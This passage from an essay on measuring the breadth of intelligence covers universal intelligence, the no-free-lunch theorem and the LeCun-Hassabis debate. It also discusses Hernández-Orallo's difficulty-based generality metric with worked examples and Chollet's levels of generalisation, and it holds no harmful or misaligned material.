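Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the choice of reference machine can go wrong. They focus on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier and that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives a huge weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy,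 but after a single departure it never gives any reward again.

Under that machine, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI built on such a machine also follows the chosen policy, because it never disobeys and so never learns that the threat is empty. If the policy is terrible, this AIXI scores close to the minimum when assessed with an ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter can also leave AIXI unchanged and rig the measure instead, by giving nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes whatever AIXI does first and rewards every other opening action.

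The choice of reference machine matters less for pure prediction than for acting. A different machine adds only a limited number of prediction mistakes, because the predictor sees the right answer each time, whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent that has to act may never try the one action that would correct its beliefs.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and an assessor would have to choose one deliberately. Legg and Veness got much the same ranking when they made several small changes to their machine. But nobody has a good definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 based on how easily machines simulate each other, but the stable distribution he needed does not exist. Leike and Hutter also considered accepting only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose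 the standard. Assessors can probably trust the measure to rank the basic learner above the random agent. It is much less useful for comparing two systems that are good at different things, which is where assessors most need help.

Some critics reject the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out that E in the formula can be a smaller set of environments. The resulting measure no longer claims to be universal, but the choice of tasks is explicit.

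Ben Goertzel's "intellectual breadth", proposed in 2010, measures only how widely an agent's success is spread across contexts, whereas universal intelligence combines breadth with how well the agent performs. The assessor multiplies the agent's score in each context by that context's weight, then divides each result by their total to get shares that sum to 1. Intellectual breadth is the entropy of those shares, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each share. It is zero when all of the agent's success comes from one context and highest when the success is spread evenly.

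With four equally weighted domains, system A has an entropy of 0 bits and system B has 2. Splitting board games into five equally weighted domains raises A to 2.3 bits and B to 3, so B stays ahead, which it does not do when scores are averaged. But a system that scores only 0.01 on everything gets the same entropy as B, because the division removes the level of performance. The split also makes A look broader than a system that translates and codes perfectly but does nothing else, which gets 1 bit. Entropy is a useful second number to report, though it also depends on the list of domains.

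### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that no system can be broadly competent. The best-known version, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, concerns a program that searches a finite set of options for a good one, testing them one at a time without repeats. If every possible way of assigning values to the options gets the same weight, then all search methods do equally well on average, including picking options at random.

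A similar result holds for learning from examples. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove it by counting functions. Suppose an unknown function takes one of n inputs and gives one of k outputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. Exactly k^(n−m) functions fit these outputs. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each possible output. If every function has equal weight, each output therefore has a probability of 1/k, the same as before the learner saw anything.

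In one example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to say what 0 gives. Almost anyone would say 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit those three pairs, and they split evenly among the 19 possible answers. One fairly short cubic formula fits all three pairs and gives 9 for 0.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a series of problems and show that experience with earlier problems does not help. Even if the learner has seen the complete solution to each earlier problem, every possible function remains equally likely for the next. To learn anything, a learner has to start out expecting some functions more than others.

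All of this is correct, but it depends on giving every function the same weight. That is a very odd assumption about the world, even if it sounds neutral, because nearly all functions have no pattern. For example, there are 2^1,048,576 functions that answer yes or no to each possible string of 20 bits, and fewer than one in a thousand of them have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list of answers. If the world's problems were drawn from this collection, they would be mostly noise, and no creature could learn anything from them.

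Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the real problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. Highly complex, patternless data is rare in practice. A learner that prefers simple answers can succeed on simple data, so the no free lunch theorem may not limit practical machine learning much.

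In 2017, Daniel Ashlock and colleagues made a similar case for video games in *General Video Game Playing Escapes the No Free Lunch Theorem*. The games that people write are a tiny and unusual part of everything a computer could run, so one program can be better than another across all of them. No program was best at every game in GVGAI, and the argument doesn't imply that one would be.

The claim that real problems are simple also needs some care. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that simplicity depends on the language of description, and that a suitable language can make any preference look like a preference for simplicity. They propose measuring simplicity relative to everything the learner can already access. To a reader who has memorised *Hamlet*, the title is a complete description of the text. This is a reasonable account of learning, but it does not give an assessor one correct set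 of weights, because what is simple then depends on the learner.

The theorem has a fairly limited consequence for measuring breadth. No system is broad over all possible problems weighted equally, so anyone who claims that a system is broad has to specify over which problems. Equal weighting is itself a choice, and it is a poor one for this purpose.

### Is anyone's intelligence general?

In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long one of Meta's leading AI researchers, called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised. He later went further on a podcast, saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only have the illusion of being general, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He gave chess as one example, saying that people are bad at it compared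 with machines because they lack the memory to search through enough moves.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it meets. He used "general" to mean that a system's design allows it to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers both human brains and large AI models approximately general in this sense. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

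LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains have the full power of a general computer. Even if brains do, they argue, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot see the problems they cannot handle. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess for a human, but it is not hard to write a program that plays much better.

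A little experimental evidence supports this. Legg and Veness mention a test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people exploring small artificial environments with random connections did no better than a simple learning program. Legg and Veness suspect that patterns of this kind suit algorithms better than people, which is roughly LeCun's point.

Hassabis's definition is flawed because it leaves out time. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop could try every possible program until one worked, so by this definition it would be as general as a person. Legg and Hutter had already noted that such blind search takes hardly any intelligence. People seem impressive because of how much they learn in the time they have.

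But Goldfeder and colleagues use a definition that nothing could meet. They want "general" to mean everything, and reject any narrower definition as inconsistent. Human breadth is close to zero if all possible functions count equally, but large if the tasks are ones that some person has had a reason to do. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which set of tasks the word should refer to. They anticipate this reply and answer that the wording matters because it sets the goal for a whole field. That is a fair reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't make a person and a chess engine equally narrow.

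Goldfeder and colleagues also draw more from the no-free-lunch theorem than it proves. They argue that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The theorem doesn't involve energy, and the argument works only if each task needs its own share. When tasks have something in common, practice on one can help with another, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. Training on several tasks can also do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity, which may be why SIMA 2 did worse on science questions after it was trained on games. How much performance a system loses by being broad therefore has to be measured in each case.

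Some researchers propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they cannot. The researchers would measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. They consider this better than using a long list of abilities, because nobody could finish testing every skill. They expect progress to come from specialised systems, and doubt that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at either.

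Speed of learning is worth measuring, but measuring it still requires choosing tasks. A system may learn a board game in an hour and fail to learn a language in a year, so its overall speed depends on which tasks are included and how much weight each one gets. Goldfeder and colleagues include only tasks with "utility", a term they say they have not yet defined precisely. They regard the definition as largely separate from their argument, but it may decide the result when an assessor compares two systems.

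David Barack and Andrew Jaegle's *Extended Intelligence* (2022) treats intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. It argues that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, including its tools and surroundings. If the context changes, the agent may no longer succeed. Every task is a particular task in a particular setting, so on this view no task is "general", and intelligence is always the ability to do particular tasks.

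This is a good objection to any single test that claims to measure general ability, and it supports assessing a model together with its harness. It is less of an objection to measuring breadth, which is a property of a collection of tasks, because some collections are more varied than others even if no single task is general. The argument does mean that the collection should vary the setting as well as the subject. For example, a system that translates well only after someone has cleaned up the text should get less credit than one that can also translate from a bad scan.

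### Choices that people use in practice

Most assessors choose tasks by looking at people, partly because the results are for people. One option is to use the tasks that people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Hassabis's definition of AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This definition is broad and easy to understand, but the word "cognitive" excludes physical work such as plumbing. The definition also gives no credit for abilities no person has, such as navigating by echoes like a bat.

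The standard also depends on whether "people" means one person or everybody. An educated adult can plan a trip and follow an argument, but few are good at both medicine and advanced mathematics, while humanity as a whole can do both. A system could match an educated adult and still be far from matching humanity as a whole. A list of everything people can do also comes without weights, so someone has to decide how much tying a knot should count relative to proving a theorem.

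A second option is to count the tasks that people are paid for. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested this as a test of human-level AI in 2005, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". This option is attractive because the economy supplies weights, such as wages or hours worked. These can give different weights to the same job, since an hour of surgery costs far more than an hour of cleaning, but cleaners work many more hours in total than surgeons. OpenAI's definition does not specify which to use.

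A list of tasks drawn from paid work leaves out raising one's own children, keeping a friend company and learning for its own sake. It also leaves out useful work that nobody is paid to do yet because nobody can do it. Weights based on wages also change over time. People were once paid to calculate by hand, until machines made calculation nearly free. A system that makes a task cheap therefore lowers that task's weight, so the system's measured breadth may fall even though it has lost no ability.

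The third option is to borrow from psychology, as in the ten-domain test of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out how to write questions that give stable scores and how to group them, which saves the assessor a lot of arbitrary decisions. But most of these tests are designed to tell people apart, so test designers tend to drop questions that every healthy adult gets right.

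Intelligence tests for people have no need to cover abilities that almost every adult has, such as walking into a strange kitchen and finding a cup. Machines often lack these abilities, so a machine could do well on the test and still be unable to find the cup. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easiest, such as moving around, is hard for computers, while chess turned out to be much easier for them. The way these tests group abilities also may not carry over to machines, because the groupings come from how scores vary among people. A machine that is good at one kind of question in a group may be bad at the rest.

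An assessor who has to pick one of these can at least publish the separate scores and weights, then recalculate the result with other reasonable weights. If the same system leads every time, the choice hardly matters. If the order changes, the weight at which it changes is more informative than the average. For example, A leads B only if board games count for more than 30% of the total. Readers who know what they need the system for can then decide whether board games deserve that much weight.

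## Separating breadth from ability by the difficulty of tasks

System B in the example above scores 0.3 in each of the four domains, which it could do in at least two ways. It may solve the easiest 30% of the tasks in every domain and fail all the harder ones. Or it may have odd specialities, such as translating recipes perfectly but failing to translate "good morning". Both cases give the same score in every domain, so changing the weights of the domains can't distinguish them. To do that, the assessor needs to know the difficulty of the tasks B solved and of those it failed.

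Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, makes a similar point about mazes. A system that solves 80% of the mazes in a test is probably better than one that solves 50%, but if all the mazes were tiny, neither may be much good. An assessor would learn more by finding the largest maze that each system can reliably solve. Burden also considers a hypothetical Deep Blue that could beat the world champion but lose to an amateur. Its average result might look respectable, but nobody would know what to expect from its next game.

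*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of generality that takes difficulty into account. It introduces the measure with two imaginary agents that each take six tests of four questions. Both answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly, an average of 0.625. Agent 1 gets two or three questions right on every test. Agent 2 gets full marks on three tests, misses one question on a fourth, and scores zero on the other two. The variance of the six scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is 0.016 for agent 1 and 0.203 for agent 2, so agent 1 looks more general.

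But the questions also belong to four domains that cut across the tests, and agent 1 gets every question in one domain wrong, however easy it is. Agent 2 is consistently good at easy questions, and its results drop sharply as the questions get harder. Agent 1 therefore fails in a whole domain despite its even scores, while agent 2's uneven scores reflect only a limit on how difficult a question it can answer. Calculating the variance across the 24 individual questions doesn't distinguish the agents, because it is about 0.23 for both.

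### From a list of results to a curve

The assessor first gives every task a difficulty, h. Ideally this comes from a property of the task itself, such as the number of things to remember or the amount of noise in a picture. Otherwise, the assessor can estimate it from how many other systems fail the task. The assessor then plots the share of tasks the system solves at each difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this plot the agent characteristic curve. It usually falls as difficulty increases, though real curves are often bumpy.

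Two numbers summarise the curve. Capability is the area under it, and generality depends on how close the curve is to a single steep drop. The formulas, with each integral running over all difficulties from 0 upwards, are:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

- ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves, from 0 to 1.
- Ψ is the system's capability, in the same units as difficulty.
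- M counts each success in proportion to its difficulty, so M/Ψ is the average difficulty of the system's successes.
- S is the spread, which is zero for a single vertical drop.
- Γ is the generality, the reciprocal of the spread.

The formula for spread compares the system with an ideal one of the same capability. If a system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing above it, its successes lie evenly between 0 and Ψ. Their average difficulty is then Ψ/2, so M is Ψ²/2 and 2M − Ψ² is zero. If the average difficulty of the successes is higher than Ψ/2, the system must have solved some harder tasks while missing easier ones.

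The calculation is easy to do by hand when the success rate is constant within each band of difficulty. The four systems below took tests with difficulties from 0 to 4. All four solve half of the tasks and have a capability of 2.

| System | Difficulty 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| X | 100% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2.25 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
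| Y | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 6 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

Each band is one unit wide, so it adds its success rate to Ψ and its success rate times its midpoint to M. For system X, Ψ is 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 2, and M is 1 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 2.25. The spread is √(4.5 − 4), or about 0.71.

No system with a capability of 2 can have a smaller spread than W. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, filling the curve from the left, starting with the easiest tasks, gives the smallest possible M for an area of 2. Moving any success to a harder task raises M and therefore the spread. W succeeds at every task up to the limit of its ability, which is why Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call such a system fully general.

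The spread also has a fairly intuitive meaning when success fades gradually. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that if the curve's decline follows a normal distribution, the spread equals that distribution's standard deviation. A system with a capability of 10 and a spread of 1 would then solve about 84% of tasks at difficulty 9 and 16% at difficulty 11.

Fully general systems are also easy to rank. If the same difficulty scale applies to two of them, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. Other systems are hard to place on a single line of breadth because two of them may each solve tasks that the other can't.

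### What the measure gets right, and what it leaves out

Generality depends on the units of difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale it to run from −1 to +1. A system like W gets +1, a system with a flat curve, like Y, gets 0, and a system that solves only the hardest tasks, like Z, gets −1. A system that succeeds at random, regardless of difficulty, typically gets about 0.

This normalised generality works quite well on the earlier board-game example. Suppose every domain has the same mix of difficulties. System A, which can only play board games, then solves a quarter of the tasks at each difficulty, so its curve is flat and its normalised generality is 0. Splitting board games into five domains raises the curve from 0.25 to 0.625, but the curve stays flat and the result is still 0. If System B solves the easiest 30% of each domain, it gets +1. If B instead solves tasks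 from odd specialities at every level of difficulty, it gets 0, like A.

But the assessor has to rate chess problems and translations on a single difficulty scale. If they rated every board-game task as easier than every other task, A would solve everything up to some difficulty and nothing above it, and would count as fully general. Choosing the scale therefore gives the assessor some of the freedom they had in choosing weights. A claim that one task is harder than another may still be easier to defend than a claim that board games deserve 30% of the total.

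A weak system can also have infinite generality. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compare an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 with one that solves everything up to difficulty 2. Both have infinite generality, though the first is plainly better. They defined generality this way deliberately, so that a simple assistant that does a wide range of easy things can count as general. As a result, a system's generality is of little use unless its capability is reported too.

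The measure also applies only to the tasks in the test. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo observe that we would call a pocket calculator general for multiplication, even though it fails when the numbers have too many digits. We wouldn't say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers. But a calculator is a narrow machine, and a chess engine could likewise be fully general over a set of chess problems. The generality metric measures how consistently a system covers a set of tasks up to its limit, so it measures breadth in the everyday sense only if the set is broad.

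### Results for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to a wide variety of existing and new test results. The table gives the average normalised generality in nine of their analyses, and the correlation between normalised generality and capability.

| Test | Who or what took it | Basis of the difficulties | Average normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
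|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | Complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Distorted pictures | People, macaques and neural networks | Amount of distortion | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for smells | 10 rats | Number of smells | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises | 419 programs | Similar flowers of other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
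| Classifying irises | The same programs | Depth of a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atari games | 23 programs and a human reference | Ranking of the results | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| GVGAI games | 23 programs | Ranking of the results | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical cognition tasks | 53 orangutans | Ranking of the results | 0.74 | 0.13 |

In the maze test, people looked for the route through a lattice that collected the most yellow dots. About 13% of them had a normalised generality below 0, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some people used a fixed strategy, such as staying near the middle, that worked only on certain mazes.

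The difference between generality and capability is clearest in the letter series task, which was to continue a series of letters or fill in a missing one. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability, but most people had higher generality. The programs could solve some difficult series of the kind they were made for but failed at easy series with a different pattern, which an average score would not show.

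In the picture test, people, macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted object for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it was. People had both the highest capability and the highest generality. On the least distorted pictures, people and macaques always succeeded more than 60% of the time, and none of the networks did. Generality and capability had a correlation of 0.92, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the experiment itself may have produced it, because the range of difficulties was small.

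The rats had to tell a new smell from those they had already met, with up to 72 smells in a session. Researchers often score this task by counting a rat's correct answers before its first mistake, which assumes that its memory works perfectly until it is full. But most of the rats' accuracy barely changed as the number of smells grew. They made mistakes early and kept answering correctly long after any supposed limit, so the usual score seems to be based on a false assumption.

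Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. Their results mostly support this, except in a test of learning in simple artificial environments, where people and a basic trial-and-error program had similar capability but the program was more general. None of these comparisons includes a modern language model.

The iris test shows how much the results depend on the difficulty scale. The programs had to sort 150 flowers into three species using four measurements. One scale rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and the other if a decision tree needed many steps to classify it. Changing the scale turned the correlation between generality and capability from negative to slightly positive and changed which program was the most general. The test also confirms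 that a very narrow system can have high generality, since these programs only classify irises and still average 0.75 or more.

The results for the games and the orangutans are not comparable with those for the mazes. In the analyses based on rankings, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues turned each task into a series of pass marks of increasing difficulty. Any player that clears a high pass mark on a game also clears the lower ones for that game. The method itself therefore produces some of the downward slope, and the figures of 0.74 to 0.83 probably make the result look better than it is.

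They were also interested in Spearman's law of diminishing returns, a disputed hypothesis in psychology that scores on different tests are less strongly correlated among the most able people. In terms of the new measures, generality would fall as capability rises. The only sizeable negative correlation is for irises on the first scale. The lack of others is evidence against a general trade-off between generality and capability, but it doesn't refute Spearman's law, which is about groups of people rather than the curves of individuals.

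### Did better game-playing methods become less general?

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used an earlier version of the measure in 2018 to ask whether progress on video games came from specialisation. They analysed about 40 methods on 49 Atari games, and the 23 programs entered in the 2015 GVGAI competition on another 49 games. Each GVGAI program tried five levels of each game five times, for a total of 28,175 attempts.

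It is hard to judge the difficulty of a video game from its rules or the number of enemies. They estimated it from the results instead, using item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. The theory treats each answer as a pass or a fail and assumes that the probability of passing is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the player, b is the difficulty of the game and a is its discrimination. A player whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1, a player one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a player one unit below has 27%. A higher a makes this change more abrupt, so the game separates strong players from weak ones more sharply.

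Both the abilities and the difficulties are unknown at the start, so the software guesses the abilities, finds the difficulties that fit best, uses those to improve its estimates of the abilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. A pass on Atari meant at least matching the human score, and a pass in GVGAI meant winning at least as often as losing.

Four games, including Atari's *Tennis*, had negative discrimination, which means that weaker methods passed them more often than stronger ones. *Tennis* is hard to play well, but a program can avoid heavy losses by never serving. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo left such games out when they drew the curves. This is common practice in exam design, but here, as they warn, it may have made the methods look more general than they were, because it removed some of the games at which strong methods did badly.

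They then compared two measures of how even a method's results were. Regularity is the reciprocal of the variance of all the method's scores, regardless of difficulty. For generality, they sorted the games into bins of similar difficulty, calculated the variance within each bin, and took the reciprocal of the total. When comparing methods, they used the steepness of each curve as a proxy for generality.

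Methods with higher ability had much less even raw scores. The correlation between ability and regularity was −0.68 for Atari and −0.84 for GVGAI. The correlation between ability and generality was only −0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for GVGAI, so the unevenness seems to have come largely from differences in difficulty between games. A very weak program scores badly on every game, so its scores are even, and they spread out as it starts to win the easier ones. Measuring breadth by the evenness of scores would therefore make the methods look more specialised as they improved.

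Individual programs could also score quite differently on the two measures. AIJim, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, had high generality and low regularity, while NovTea, a planning program with more specific tuning, had high regularity but fairly low generality.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo took the weak correlations as reassurance that progress on these benchmarks had not reduced generality much. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. With 23 programs, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of around 0.4, positive or negative. Many of the Atari entries were also variants of DQN. The Atari finding is about methods rather than single trained networks.

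The results also depend on how the games are divided into bins. If all the games go into a single bin, generality becomes the same as regularity, and if the bins have too few games, the variances are unstable. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo aimed for at least four bins with ten or more games in each, which is about the finest division that some 40 usable Atari games allow.

The 2018 formula has a more basic flaw. System Z, which fails every easy task and passes every hard one, has no variance within any bin, so the formula makes it just as general as W. The 2021 version corrects this by taking into account the difficulty of the tasks a system passes.

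Estimating difficulty from results also makes a system's score depend on which other systems took the test. Suppose someone adds many copies of a program that solves only a few hard games. Those games now look easy because so many systems pass them, and the ordinary programs that fail them look less general than before. Programs are easy to copy, so this problem is more serious when testing AI than when testing people. It is the main reason to prefer measures of difficulty based on the tasks themselves.

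### Applying difficulty to language models

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators of language models should measure generality instead of intelligence. In their view, generality requires neither a fixed list of important tasks nor a hidden quality that explains success on all of them. They use the agent characteristic curve to show why an average score isn't enough. Two models with the same average may fail on different questions, one on trivial ones and the other only on the hardest, so the average can't predict how each will perform when the mix of questions changes.

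Dhar and colleagues make a good argument, but their formulas don't match it. They first define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks, which they go on to criticise. They then give a formula for spread that they attribute to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but it measures how far the difficulties of the solved tasks lie from their average. Under that formula, W and Z both have a spread of about 0.82, so a model that solves only the easy half of a test counts as exactly as general as one that solves only the hard half. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 has a spread of 2.31, so it counts as less general than W. An assessor should use the 2021 formula. Dhar and colleagues don't calculate the generality of any actual model, so no results depend on the mistake.

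An assessor needs to know how difficult questions about chemistry, law and other people's feelings are to draw a useful curve for a language model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate difficulty on 18 scales instead of one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* has since published. Hernández-Orallo is again a co-author, so most of the evidence for this approach comes from one circle of researchers.

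Each scale rates one kind of demand that a question makes, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

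The other two scales cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. One of them is volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. If a test asks for ten simple sums and gives credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of the time, even though the test requires no more mathematics than a single sum. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess, because a model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of getting a question with four options right.

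Zhou and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each scale and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and discussed their differences until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with this consensus across the scales. That is high enough for the ratings to be useful, but it doesn't show that level 4 in law is as hard as level 4 in logic.

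They then tested 15 language models and drew a curve for each model on each scale, showing its chance of success at each level. Most questions make several demands at once, so a model might fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic. To limit this, the curve for chemistry and other natural sciences includes a question at level 3 only if none of its other demands is above 3. The model's ability on each scale is the level at which its chance of success is 50%, as in item response theory.

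On natural science, for example, Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the remaining questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If the assessor repeated the level 5 questions many times, its average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Its ability would also stay the same if other models were also tested. According to the group's *ADELE technical blog*, the researchers fix the list of abilities in advance instead of extracting it from the results.

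The models' knowledge depended mainly on their size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better on logic, quantities, picking out relevant information, and understanding other minds. The finding about other minds is uncertain because only about 300 questions tested that ability.

The ratings also revealed problems with the benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil-service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time contained only easy questions. A model could therefore score low on a "reasoning" test because it lacked knowledge, or high because the questions were easy. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports that the same model can score above 90% on easy reasoning tests and below 15% on hard ones.

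The best evidence for the scales is that they help predict success on unfamiliar questions. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the ratings alone which questions the model would get right. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model they trained to predict success from the full text of the question scored 0.79 on new tasks.

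Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 preprint, the method's predictions for GPT-4o score 0.88 on the measure above for familiar tasks and 0.85 for new ones, so the claim may be slightly overstated. The ratings are still useful, and *Scales++* (2025) has already used them to choose smaller sets of test questions.

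An assessor could calculate the spread of each of the 18 curves to see whether a model has gaps in its easy chemistry or has reached its limit. To measure generality this way, the assessor should use the raw success rates, because Zhou and colleagues fit a smooth, falling curve to the results and force it towards zero at level 20, far beyond the hardest questions. Their method is sensible for estimating ability when there are few hard questions, but it would hide the bumps that reveal a gap.

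The shortage of hard questions also limits the results for strong models. Even at level 5, the best models tested succeeded well above 0% of the time, so the test never reached the difficulty at which they consistently fail. The strongest, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, answered 84% of all the questions correctly. An assessor would need harder questions to find that difficulty for newer models.

A model may also succeed on a hard question because the answer was in its training data. The last of the 18 scales, atypicality, is meant to deal with this by rating how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in other tests. The rating can only be a rough guide, because GPT-4o has no list of what was in the other models' training data.

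## Testing on tasks the system was not prepared for

A question that most systems get wrong may be easy for one that was trained on it, so a long list of tasks that a system does well may reflect its developers' preparation more than the breadth of its competence.

Chollet illustrates this with a deliberately crude program. It stores a table of situations and the right action for each, and in a new situation it repeats the action for the most similar entry. The program hardly generalises, but with enough entries it could master any video game, because its developer can generate as many situations as necessary.

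He thought the neural networks of 2019 were fairly similar to this program. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the team game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

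Developers can also build in the knowledge. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, the developers of such programs solve the puzzles and the computer merely stores their solution. Adding more kinds of puzzle doesn't prevent this if the developers can see them all beforehand, and he criticizes large collections of language tasks such as GLUE for this reason.

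A long list of tasks that a system can do is some evidence of a wider ability. Preparing separately for ten thousand tasks takes a lot of work, so a system that does them all has probably reused some skills or knowledge across tasks. But the list doesn't show how much it reused, or whether any of that would help with a new task.

### Chollet's levels of generalisation

Generalisation is success on tasks that differ from those a system was built or trained for. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, where the situation is new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, where it is new to the developers as well. A program trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on other such photographs can show only the first kind, because its engineers knew it would be tested on pictures of cats and dogs.

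He then describes four degrees of generalisation:

- **None.** A tic-tac-toe program that has worked through every possible position can't meet anything new.
- **Local generalisation, or robustness.** The system handles new examples of a familiar kind, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs.
- **Broad generalisation, or flexibility.** The system handles situations that its creators could not have foreseen, across a wide category of related tasks. One proposed test is to have a robot walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.
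- **Extreme generalisation.** The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met, across a wide and open-ended range of domains.

In 2019, Chollet put machine learning at the second level and doubted that even the most advanced systems had reached the third. He knew of extreme generalisation only in people and possibly some other animals. He used "generality" for the human version, which covers the tasks and domains of human life, and said that it is a spectrum.

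The levels are useful for describing a test, but they are hard to apply precisely. Driving is one task if the assessor is considering jobs, but many tasks if they are considering weather, road signs and pedestrians. A car that could cope with every road in the world would be flexible within driving but might be unable to do anything else.

### Skill compared with preparation

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Roughly, each task contributes this much to a system's score:

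weight × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The assessor averages this over a chosen set of tasks. The formula also accounts for the different ways training might go, and counts only those in which the system reaches the required skill.

The last three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. For each task, the reference point is the shortest program that does the task well enough, called the "solution" below.

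Priors are the share of a task's solution that the system contains before it starts training on the task. Knowledge irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to them. For example, a system that knows the history of France has about the same priors for getting through a maze as one that doesn't.
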